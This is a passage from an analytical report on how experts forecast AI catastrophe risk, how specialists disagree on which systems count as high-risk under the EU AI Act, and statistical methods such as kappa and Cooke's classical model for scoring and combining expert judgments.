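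Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised Grace's surveys for focusing on extinction and for their links to effective altruism. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. The 2023 results support that view. They were very similar to those of 2022, although the survey drew on researchers from six publication venues instead of two and had 2,778 respondents instead of 738. The choice of conferences therefore makes little difference. Self-selection could still affect every edition in the same way, since only 17% of the people invited in 2022 took part.

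Researchers answer very differently when the question is open. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that they were largely unconcerned about that threat. In the same survey, from the summer of 2024, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the opposite, according to Tech Brew (2025).

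These answers are compatible with Grace's, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. But a journalist could use one survey to write that AI researchers fear extinction and the other to write that they don't.

The organisers of the 2022 existential risk tournament found the largest effect of wording on record when they surveyed members of the public. When people gave a percentage, their median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When the organisers asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Most people have no settled opinion about such a number and are guided by how the question is asked.

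Experts should be harder to sway, but they may still be influenced. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were exactly 5%. The experts' final median for extinction from AI was 3%. No group of experts made the same forecast without seeing the list, so it is unclear whether the list affected that result.

### A mistake in LEAP's first report

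Survey organisers sometimes misread their own questions. LEAP asked experts to predict what share of its members would say, in December 2030, that a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched reality. The experts predicted 23%, which LEAP's first report originally described as the chance experts gave to rapid progress by 2030.

A share is different from a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80% or 90%. Similarly, an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, because people judge progress differently. Readers on an online forum noticed that the report had confused the two, and the institute corrected it in November 2025. The average answer of 23% was correct, but no one can convert it into a probability of rapid progress without asking the experts again.

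### Surveys from autumn 2026

More surveys followed in the autumn, but none provides an estimate like LEAP's. In a survey reported in November, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Their views on policy don't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because a researcher who puts the chance at 1% may want to slow down because 1% is too high, while one who puts it at 10% may oppose a slowdown in the belief that less careful rivals would take over.

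The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a September survey of national security professionals, carried out with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. A majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The survey had 111 respondents, according to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. Each answer depends on both the respondent's estimate of the risk and the level they would accept, so someone who would accept a 0.1% risk and estimates it at 0.2% gives the same answer as someone who would accept 20% and estimates it at 40%.

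Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a September column from a centre that polls economists, mentions extinction but mainly discusses overvalued technology companies and the possible damage to the economy if the investment boom ends badly. According to the column, the largest cloud-computing companies are investing around $800 billion this year. If an eighth of that were wasted, the $100 billion loss would meet the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe, even without any deaths.

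### What the end of 2030 will show

Most of these forecasts will be hard to score even after their deadlines pass. If dangerous capabilities cause no catastrophe by the end of 2030, the result will favour an expert who said 0.3% over one who said 21.5% by only about 1.3 to one (99.7% against 78.5%). A cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage would count as a catastrophe for the Delphi experts' forecasts but not for LEAP's 0.3%.

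Precise rules help, but they can exclude events that seem close to what people had in mind. In the ninth wave of the LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because both models had already been released. The intangible harms in the Delphi study will be even harder to judge, since people may never agree on whether AI has damaged democracy on a civilisational scale.

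## Which AI systems count as high-risk under the EU AI Act

Specialists disagree about which AI systems count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, even though the Act gives them all the same definition. The panels in the previous section disagreed partly because each defined a catastrophe differently. Estimates of the share of AI systems that are high-risk range from 5% to 58%. The duties for these systems don't start until December 2027, so regulators and courts haven't yet been able to show which estimate is closest.

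### Two routes and an exemption

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets heavy requirements for high-risk systems. It also requires providers of some systems, such as chatbots, to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. It sets no requirements for most other systems.

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to check that product before sale. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) counts 20 such product laws. The second is when the system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

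A system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and has a limited role, such as doing a narrow procedural task or preparing material for a human's assessment. Software that removes duplicate job applications could qualify. The Act always treats profiling in a listed use as high-risk, so the exemption could not cover software that builds profiles of the applicants.

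The provider, usually the company that develops the AI system, first classifies the system as high-risk or not. National market surveillance authorities can later check and overrule that classification, but they won't look at every system.

The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk by category, without requiring anyone to show that a particular system is dangerous. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces the categories to an abstract risk assessment by EU lawmakers and the Commission. A hiring tool is high-risk even if it has an excellent record. A chatbot's potential to help someone make a virus does not make it high-risk under the Act, which addresses that danger through separate rules for general-purpose models.

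### How many systems would be high-risk

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected 5–15% of AI applications to be high-risk, according to its impact assessment. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, asked for a new assessment, citing the broad definition of high-risk systems.

In the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), AI associations from several countries asked 113 start-ups to classify their own main product, and 33–50% would have called it high-risk. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), Hauer, Krafft and colleagues worked with computer scientists and lawyers to classify German AI products and projects. They found that the first draft of the Act would regulate about 30% of them in some way.

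The most detailed early study was *AI Act* (2023) by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. It covered 106 AI systems for ordinary company departments and classified 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk, one as possibly prohibited and 42 as unclear. A larger study by the appliedAI Institute, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), classified 628 German start-ups by their riskiest product.

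| Source | Sample | Version of the Act | High-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | AI applications in general | First proposal | 5–15% | Not given |
| *AI Act Impact Survey* | 113 start-ups, rating themselves | Later draft | 33–50% | Not given |
| Hauer and colleagues | German products and projects | First proposal | At most 30% | Not given |
| appliedAI | 106 business systems | Drafts | 18% | 40% |
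| appliedAI Institute | 628 German start-ups | Final text | 25% of those classified | 11% |

None of these samples is representative. About a third of the start-ups that classified themselves had not looked into the Act before the survey, and the organisers used the results to argue for changes to it. appliedAI took roughly equal numbers of systems from ten departments. Nine of its ten human-resources systems were high-risk but none of its 14 marketing systems were, so a different mix of departments would have produced a very different share of high-risk systems.

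The appliedAI Institute concludes that the Commission's 5–15% doesn't apply to German AI start-ups. But the Commission was estimating a share of applications, and the institute counted a start-up as high-risk if any one of its products was. The 628 start-ups had 2,451 products and uses between them, or about 3.9 each. If each of these had the same independent chance of being high-risk, a share of 25.4% of start-ups would require a chance of only:

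1 − (1 − 0.254)^(1/3.9) ≈ 0.07

The true share of high-risk applications is probably higher than 7%, because a start-up's products tend to resemble each other, but it could easily be below 15%. The institute also ignored the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, because the Commission had not yet explained how to apply it. Taking the exemption into account would lower the share further.

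### Why so many systems were unclear

If all the systems appliedAI classed as unclear were high-risk, the high-risk share would rise from 18% to 58%. Most of the doubts it lists are about the meaning of legal terms. For example, the draft Act covered software that allocates tasks to workers. If a program recommends who should do a job and a manager nearly always agrees, two lawyers who know exactly how the program works can still disagree about whether it allocates the task.

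The law requires banks to look for money laundering, and appliedAI could not tell whether a bank that uses AI to do so is acting on behalf of the police. It was also unsure whether AI with a safety-critical job is a "safety component" if a backup prevents harm when the AI fails. These doubts are about how the law applies, so better testing of the software wouldn't resolve them.

Other cases were unclear because facts were missing, and asking the company could settle them. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which includes the 106 systems, warns that some descriptions had too little detail. In the 2026 study, one start-up sold software that monitors batteries. The software's category depended on whether customers used it for safety in critical infrastructure or in certain regulated products, and the company's website didn't make this clear. Similarly, software that plans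 shifts may be low-risk if it uses only the expected number of customers, but high-risk if it uses employees' personal characteristics.

The share of cases labelled unclear fell from 40% in the first study to 11% in the second. In the second study, when a reviewer disagreed with a proposed label, the two reviewers talked and chose the "most reasonable" class. This probably gave many doubtful cases a definite label, so the law didn't necessarily become clearer by the same amount. A survey that offers no "unclear" option can hide the same kind of doubt.

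appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk category when in doubt, to be safe. Its discussions with EU institutions, however, suggested that most of the unclear systems could be low-risk. So experts who correctly predicted how companies would classify these systems might be wrong about how regulators would.

### Agreement beyond chance

One way to measure such disagreement is to give several people the same systems and count how often they choose the same category. The raw percentage can mislead, because people who answered at random would sometimes agree too. Suppose two lawyers classify 100 systems:

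| | Lawyer B: high-risk | Lawyer B: not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: high-risk | 10 | 10 |
| Lawyer A: not high-risk | 10 | 70 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 systems. But each calls 20% of the systems high-risk, so if they had assigned those labels at random, both would have said "high-risk" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "not high-risk" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), for 68% agreement by chance.

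Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap they closed:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low kappa here makes sense because the lawyers agreed on only ten of the 30 systems that at least one of them called high-risk.

The problem is worst for rare categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators sorted 300 records of how people responded to AI failures. They agreed 97.7% of the time on whether a record belonged under "model alignment", but kappa was only 0.76. One annotator put 12 records there and the other put 19.

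Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks in language models with a ranking based on recorded incidents. Experts ranked prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) first, but it was 12th in the incident data. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.20. With only 17 risks, the 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, which is consistent with anything from no agreement to moderate agreement.

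### How often classifiers agree

*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of people classifying AI systems under the Act. Sixteen people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, read short descriptions of eight systems. The draft Act mentioned four of the systems, which made their category fairly obvious, and the other four came from academic discussions of hard cases. Each participant classified four of the eight systems using the text of the draft and the rest using the researchers' own decision tree.

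They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of people. Values above 0.8 are satisfactory, and values from 0.67 to 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. Every value was far lower:

| Participants | Obvious cases, text only | Obvious cases, with tree | Hard cases, text only | Hard cases, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
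| Other backgrounds | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| All 16 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Even on the obvious cases, participants with a legal background chose the correct category only 71% of the time without the tree and 79% with it. Each percentage is based on just 14 answers, so the improvement is one extra correct answer.

In one of the hard cases, all participants read the same description of a system that detects when a truck driver is tired and plays a sound to keep the driver going. Some wanted to ban it because they thought it manipulates people and offends human dignity. Others thought it would benefit drivers and employers, and called it high-risk. The tree may have made such disagreements worse, because its first question is whether a system could significantly harm fundamental rights and EU values.

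The study was small and used a draft of the Act, so agreement under the final text could be higher. Schnitzer and colleagues tested a questionnaire based on the final text with 78 employees of one large company, who classified their own AI systems. They didn't measure agreement, but 21 of the 67 employees who worked alone had trouble with particular questions. Nine of those 21 people named the question about product-safety law, which involves knowing when each of the 20 laws requires an outside check. Even people who know one of those laws well can make mistakes, because the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define "safety component" differently.

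Sorting the Act's own text seems easier. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the requirements for high-risk systems into three groups, with an overall kappa of 0.69. Judging whether a provider has met the requirements is harder, at least in some cases. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts rated each technical document for compliance on a five-point scale. One expert gave a credit-scoring system a 1, while the other two gave it a 5. Alpha was about 0.65 overall and rose to 0.79 without one unusually strict rater and one unusually lenient one.

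Studies that compare people with language models report much higher agreement. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), two authors and a model classified 138 uses of AI and agreed on 85%. Some of that agreement could also be due to chance. If both sides had put 80% of the uses in one category and 20% in another, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be only 0.53.

The appliedAI Institute had five language models vote on each start-up's products, and two reviewers then checked the results. The final labels for start-ups matched the models' in 501 of 559 cases (89.6%, kappa 0.84). The reviewers saw the models' answers and reasoning before deciding, so their judgments weren't independent. The institute doesn't report how often the two reviewers disagreed with each other.

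The reviewers also moved 55 of the 197 start-ups that the models had classified as high-risk out of that category, and moved none into it. Without human review, the study would have reported that 35% of start-ups were high-risk instead of 25%. The reviewers may well have been right, but the institute concedes that they may have misclassified some cases.

Invented cases avoid this problem because their designers choose the answer in advance. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested a language model on generated scenarios. The model found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of its high-risk labels were correct. It had more trouble telling the two lower categories apart because the Act defines them less clearly. Real products rarely fit a category as neatly as scenarios written to illustrate it.

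A grader can also expect a more definite answer than the law supports. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested AI assistants on questions about the Act. In one reply, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 said that a system "would not normally be high-risk unless" it fell within a high-risk category. The grader marked this as too ambiguous because the expected answer was a plain no, although a careful lawyer might have qualified the answer in the same way.

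### The state of the rules in December 2026

The Commission had to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). It missed that deadline and released a draft on 19 May (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The public could comment until 23 July. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026), the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but the Commission doesn't seem to have done so by early December.

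Even the final guidelines will not be binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines, so they should still matter a great deal in practice.

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the duties, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028 to comply, which is longer than stand-alone systems have.

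No regulator or court appears to have ruled on a disputed high-risk classification yet, so researchers can't compare the surveys with official decisions as they have for the FDA's committees. A kappa of 0.8 between two lawyers would show that they read the Act similarly, but a court could still reject their reading.

The draft guidelines include examples of systems that should or should not count as high-risk, which researchers could use for a modest test. They could give the descriptions, without the Commission's answers, to specialists who haven't read the draft and count how many systems they classify as the Commission did. The result would show only how well those specialists predict the Commission's view.

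### General-purpose models and the scientific panel

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks, so the Act classifies it by whether it poses systemic risk rather than by a list of uses. According to the definition quoted in *Design of a Quality Management System* (2024), systemic risk is specific to the most capable models and significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights.

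Under the text adopted in 2024, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of users.

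Predicting this classification may therefore take less knowledge of biology or hacking than predicting whether a model will cross an AI company's own threshold. For most large models, a good estimate of the computing power used in training would be enough.

The Act gives experts a formal role through a scientific panel of independent specialists whom the Commission selects. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Unlike an FDA committee, the panel can raise concerns without being asked.

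An alert doesn't bind the Commission. After informing a board of representatives from the member states, the Commission may demand information from the provider, evaluate the model and designate it as posing systemic risk. It may ultimately restrict the model or take it off the market. But the Act uses "may" for each of these steps, so the Commission could leave the classification unchanged after an alert.

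The panel is already at work. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, met the Act's advisory forum in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk's account of the meeting doesn't mention an alert, though the panel may still have sent one. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many occurred and how the companies changed their safeguards afterwards. Uuk links these questions to the incidents and doesn't mention a warning from the panel.

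## How to score experts and combine their answers

The simplest way to combine a panel's answers into a number that a reviewer can use is to count every expert equally. Other methods give more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers (performance weighting), adjust the combined forecast afterwards, or add AI models as extra forecasters. Good evidence supports performance weighting in engineering and public health, but its main database contains no panel on AI.

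### Means and medians

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that an AI system will cause a disaster within five years. In the second row, only the last expert's answer has changed:

| Estimates | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1% | 0.42% | 0.31% | 0.3% |
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 20% | 4.22% | 0.57% | 0.3% |

That one answer makes the mean ten times as high but does not change the median. The geometric mean (here the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together) less than doubles, but a single answer of zero would make it zero.

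Whether to use the median or the mean depends on why the fifth expert disagrees. Using the median makes sense if that expert misread the question, but it discards the panel's best information if they have seen an unpublished test result. A reviewer who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be the one who is right should use the mean, because the rules of probability give that answer.

For quantities such as a test score or a number of infections, organisers can ask each expert for a range as well as a best estimate. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel of 48 experts on food poisoning, who were asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, but the experts' middle estimates averaged 533. When the researchers averaged the experts'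 whole probability distributions instead, the median of the result was close to 200. They didn't report the median of the 48 estimates, which would also have been less affected by a few very high answers.

Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges is a common mistake. If one expert is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions instead keeps both possibilities.

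### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of performance weighting in the 1980s and called it the classical model. Organisers ask the experts the questions they want answered, along with typically around ten test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the organisers do or soon will.

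For every question, each expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit those percentages. As Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets it out:

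Calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here N is the number of test questions, pᵢ is the expected share for range i (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05), and sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in it. An empty range adds nothing to the sum. χ² is a random number from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how far the shares differ from the expected ones by chance. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

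Two experts who each answer ten test questions might get these results:

| | Lowest range | Second range | Third range | Highest range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of true values | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.000005 |

For expert A, the part of the formula after the "≥" sign is:

2 × 10 × (2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)) ≈ 0.89

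A perfectly calibrated expert would reach 0.89 or more 83% of the time, which is the highest possible score on ten questions because a true value can't be split between ranges. The same calculation gives 27.3 for expert B. B's ranges should have held nine of the ten true values but held only two, which is severe overconfidence.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score that rewards narrow ones. The organisers take the smallest interval that contains all the experts' numbers and the true value, and extend it a little at both ends. On an ordinary scale, the score for one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the interval that range i takes up. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who says 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who says 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The organisers then average each expert's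 scores over the questions.

Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. If these information scores are typical of both experts, A's weight is 0.83 × 0.23 ≈ 0.19 and B's is 0.000005 × 1.15 ≈ 0.000006. A counts about 30,000 times as much as B, even though B's ranges are much narrower. Calibration scores vary so widely that they nearly always determine the weights, and information matters mainly between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

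The last step in setting the weights is to drop experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. Cooke included the cut-off because experts might otherwise raise their expected score by giving numbers they don't believe. The theory doesn't fix its level, so the organisers usually try different levels and keep the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. They then take a weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions.

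The cut-off can leave one expert with all the weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists the scores for 33 panels, and in 12 of them the weighted combination was identical to the best single expert. Some organisers prefer a cut-off low enough to give everyone some weight.

Luck also affects the weights more than their precision suggests. A perfectly calibrated expert's calibration score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts have the same information score, one will get at least three times the other's weight about a third of the time.

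### Cooke's scores and Brier scores

Organisers could also weight experts by their Brier scores, which suit yes-or-no questions better than Cooke's three numbers do. Cooke opposes this and gives an example in *Response to discussants* (2008). Two forecasters each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% for 100 days each. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains on the days given a probability below 50% and always rains on the others. The badly calibrated forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17 (lower is better).

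Whether that is a fault depends on how the forecasts are used. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should listen to the second forecaster rather than the first, even though the second's "65%" can't be taken literally. A reviewer who needs to know which of ten models will turn out to be dangerous should likewise prefer the second kind of forecaster. But a reviewer who wants to know how large a risk is, and whether it exceeds some limit, needs probabilities that match how often the predicted events happen.

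### The evidence for performance weighting

Experts differ enough for weighting to matter. By 2020 the database held 49 panels formed since 2006, with 530 experts. About three-quarters of them scored below 0.05 on calibration, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi. If all had been well calibrated, only about one in 20 would have scored so low.

These differences aren't only due to chance. The researchers shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real people's answers. If skill made no difference, only two or three of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score in the top 5% of their shuffled versions' scores, but 20 did. The researchers estimated that skill might still make no difference in about a fifth of the panels.

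Weighting experts by performance gave better overall scores (calibration times information) than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke studied. This is weak evidence, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, instead left out one test question at a time, worked out the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favorable would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

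Cooke replied that leaving out single questions is unfair to the method. Suppose two experts give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads, and it lands heads and tails equally often, so they deserve equal weight. If one tail is left out, the remaining results favour the first expert by four to one. The weighted forecast for tails then drops from 50% to 32%, and it is tested on the omitted tail. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so the weighted forecast does worse than equal weighting in both cases.

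Cooke instead split the test questions of 13 panels in half, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Colson and Cooke later set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting won in 26 of 33 panels, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi added newer panels. Chance would produce 42 or more wins less than once in a million tries.

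On the held-out questions, performance weighting was slightly worse calibrated than equal weighting, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54. It won because its ranges were much narrower. Colson and Cooke found that its information score was about twice that of equal weighting, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range. So a reviewer who is mainly worried about overconfidence has less reason to use it than the 42 wins suggest.

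Performance weighting also brings only a modest gain for anyone who just wants a best estimate. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as averaging their distributions with equal weights. Equal weighting's errors were therefore only about 1.13 times those of performance weighting. Most of the improvement over averaging middle estimates came from asking experts for ranges and averaging the resulting distributions, which requires no test questions.

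Independent researchers have had mixed results with Cooke's method. Colson and Cooke report that Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng, using Clemen's procedure, found a significant advantage for the method in a set of 28 panels but not in a later set of 40. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the most favourable studies, though the data are public.

### Test questions for AI risk

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists the subjects in the database. The closest to AI risk are terrorism, political violence, geopolitics and the doses at which biological weapons make people ill. In the biological weapons study, performance weighting scored twice as high as equal weighting on held-out questions. In a study on the effectiveness of surgery, it scored less than half as high as equal weighting. Performance weighting does better on average, but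 organisers can't count on it doing better in any one panel.

Cooke and colleagues suggest drawing test questions from finished but unpublished experiments, and panels on dangerous capabilities could do the same. An AI company usually has results on a new model weeks before it releases them. It could ask outside biologists to estimate the model's score on a set of laboratory questions, or the number of errors specialists found in the model's plans. The organisers of the Active Site trial could have asked experts how many beginners would grow cells and how many days they would need. The answers are quantities, so these questions suit Cooke's method, and an expert who answers them well has shown some knowledge of what AI can do in biology.

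In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic method on the debate about AI risk. They asked experts to draw up networks of questions whose answers would be informative about a larger question. If enough of these questions resolve soon, they could also serve as test questions.

Having few test questions is a serious problem because an expert's weight can depend heavily on which ones are used. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 13 questions at a time, which can be done in 560 ways. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. The biology surveys described earlier had only one or two checkable results each.

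An expert's errors on questions about AI test scores also tend to be correlated, but Cooke's formula treats them as independent. If models improve faster than expected, the scores on ten tests may all exceed the highest numbers an expert gave. The formula would then give that expert a calibration score of less than one in a trillion, even though they made only one mistake, which was to underestimate how fast models would improve. An organiser can reduce this problem by mixing questions about test scores with questions about laboratory results, prices and official decisions.

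Cooke's cross-validation shows that experts who do well on some test questions do well on others about the same subject, all with answers that people can look up. That skill may not carry over to the questions organisers care about, whose answers, as Colson and Cooke acknowledge, are rarely observed. The test questions are similar to questions such as how much a model will help beginners in a laboratory, but much less similar to questions about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The 2022 tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about such risks. Performance weighting is therefore worth trying for questions about what a system can do, but there is no evidence yet that it would improve estimates of catastrophic harm.

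It also takes more work than an ordinary poll. Cooke and colleagues recommend interviews or supervised meetings, run by an analyst who understands the statistics. They advise against sending a questionnaire to a long list of experts and hoping enough reply.

### Correlated errors

A standard formula shows how much shared mistakes reduce the benefit of averaging. Suppose there are n experts, their errors all have the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and every pair of experts has errors with correlation r. The error of their mean then has the variance:

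σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The mean of m independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the panel:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The table applies this to three panels from earlier sections: the staff Anthropic surveyed about Opus 4.6, the forecasters of the Active Site trial, and the participants in the Delphi study of AI risks.

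| Panel | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 employees | 16 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 77 forecasters | 77 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 272 Delphi experts | 272 | 18.7 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the 272 experts provide about as much information as five independent ones. Recruiting thousands more would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent experts, m, can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 here. Choosing less correlated experts helps much more than adding experts. With a correlation of 0.1, 16 people are equivalent to 6.4 independent experts, more than the 272 are. If a panel is made up mostly of AI policy researchers, the next recruit should probably come from another field.

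A margin of error that treats the experts as independent will be far too narrow. With 272 experts and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the margin should be about seven times as wide to show how far the mean might be from the truth.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. The formula applies to a plain mean of experts who are equally accurate and equally correlated, but AI panels often contain camps whose members agree with each other much more than with the other side. It also assumes that the experts are right on average, so if they all tend to underestimate AI progress, that error is additional. The 0.2 used for r is only an illustration. Measuring r would require the same experts' errors on many questions with known answers, which no panel on AI catastrophe has.

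Some evidence from other fields is more encouraging. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, Wilson and Farrow found that very few experts on older panels that used the classical model had strongly correlated errors. But those panels answered questions from engineering and science, where experts may draw on more varied experience.

In principle, organisers could correct for correlation by giving less weight to experts who make the same mistakes. Economists have long tried this with forecasts. *Combining Economic Forecasts* (Clemen and Winkler, 1986) compared methods that allow for dependence between forecasters with methods that don't. In economics, simple averages have often done as well as more elaborate weights because forecasters' records are too short to estimate the correlations well, and the records of AI panels are even shorter.

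### Discussion

Discussion can correct misunderstandings and spread information that only one expert had, but it can also make the experts' errors more alike. If discussion raised the correlation among 272 experts' errors from 0.2 to 0.4, they would be equivalent to 2.5 independent experts instead of 4.9. The variance of each expert's error would have to fall by half to offset this.

A partial remedy is to collect answers both before and after the discussion and publish both sets. If the estimates moved closer together, readers can then look for the argument or fact that moved them. In Cooke's panels, whether experts were interviewed alone or brought together made no clear difference to how much performance weighting helped.

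### Pushing probabilities away from 50%

An average of probabilities can be too cautious. Suppose ten experts have each seen a different piece of evidence, and each piece alone justifies a 70% chance that a model will pass a test. Someone who had seen all ten pieces would be much surer than 70%, but the mean and the median are both 70%. Some organisers therefore push the combined probability p away from 50%, for instance with:

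p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84% and one of 30% becomes 16%. The value of a should come from earlier questions with known answers.

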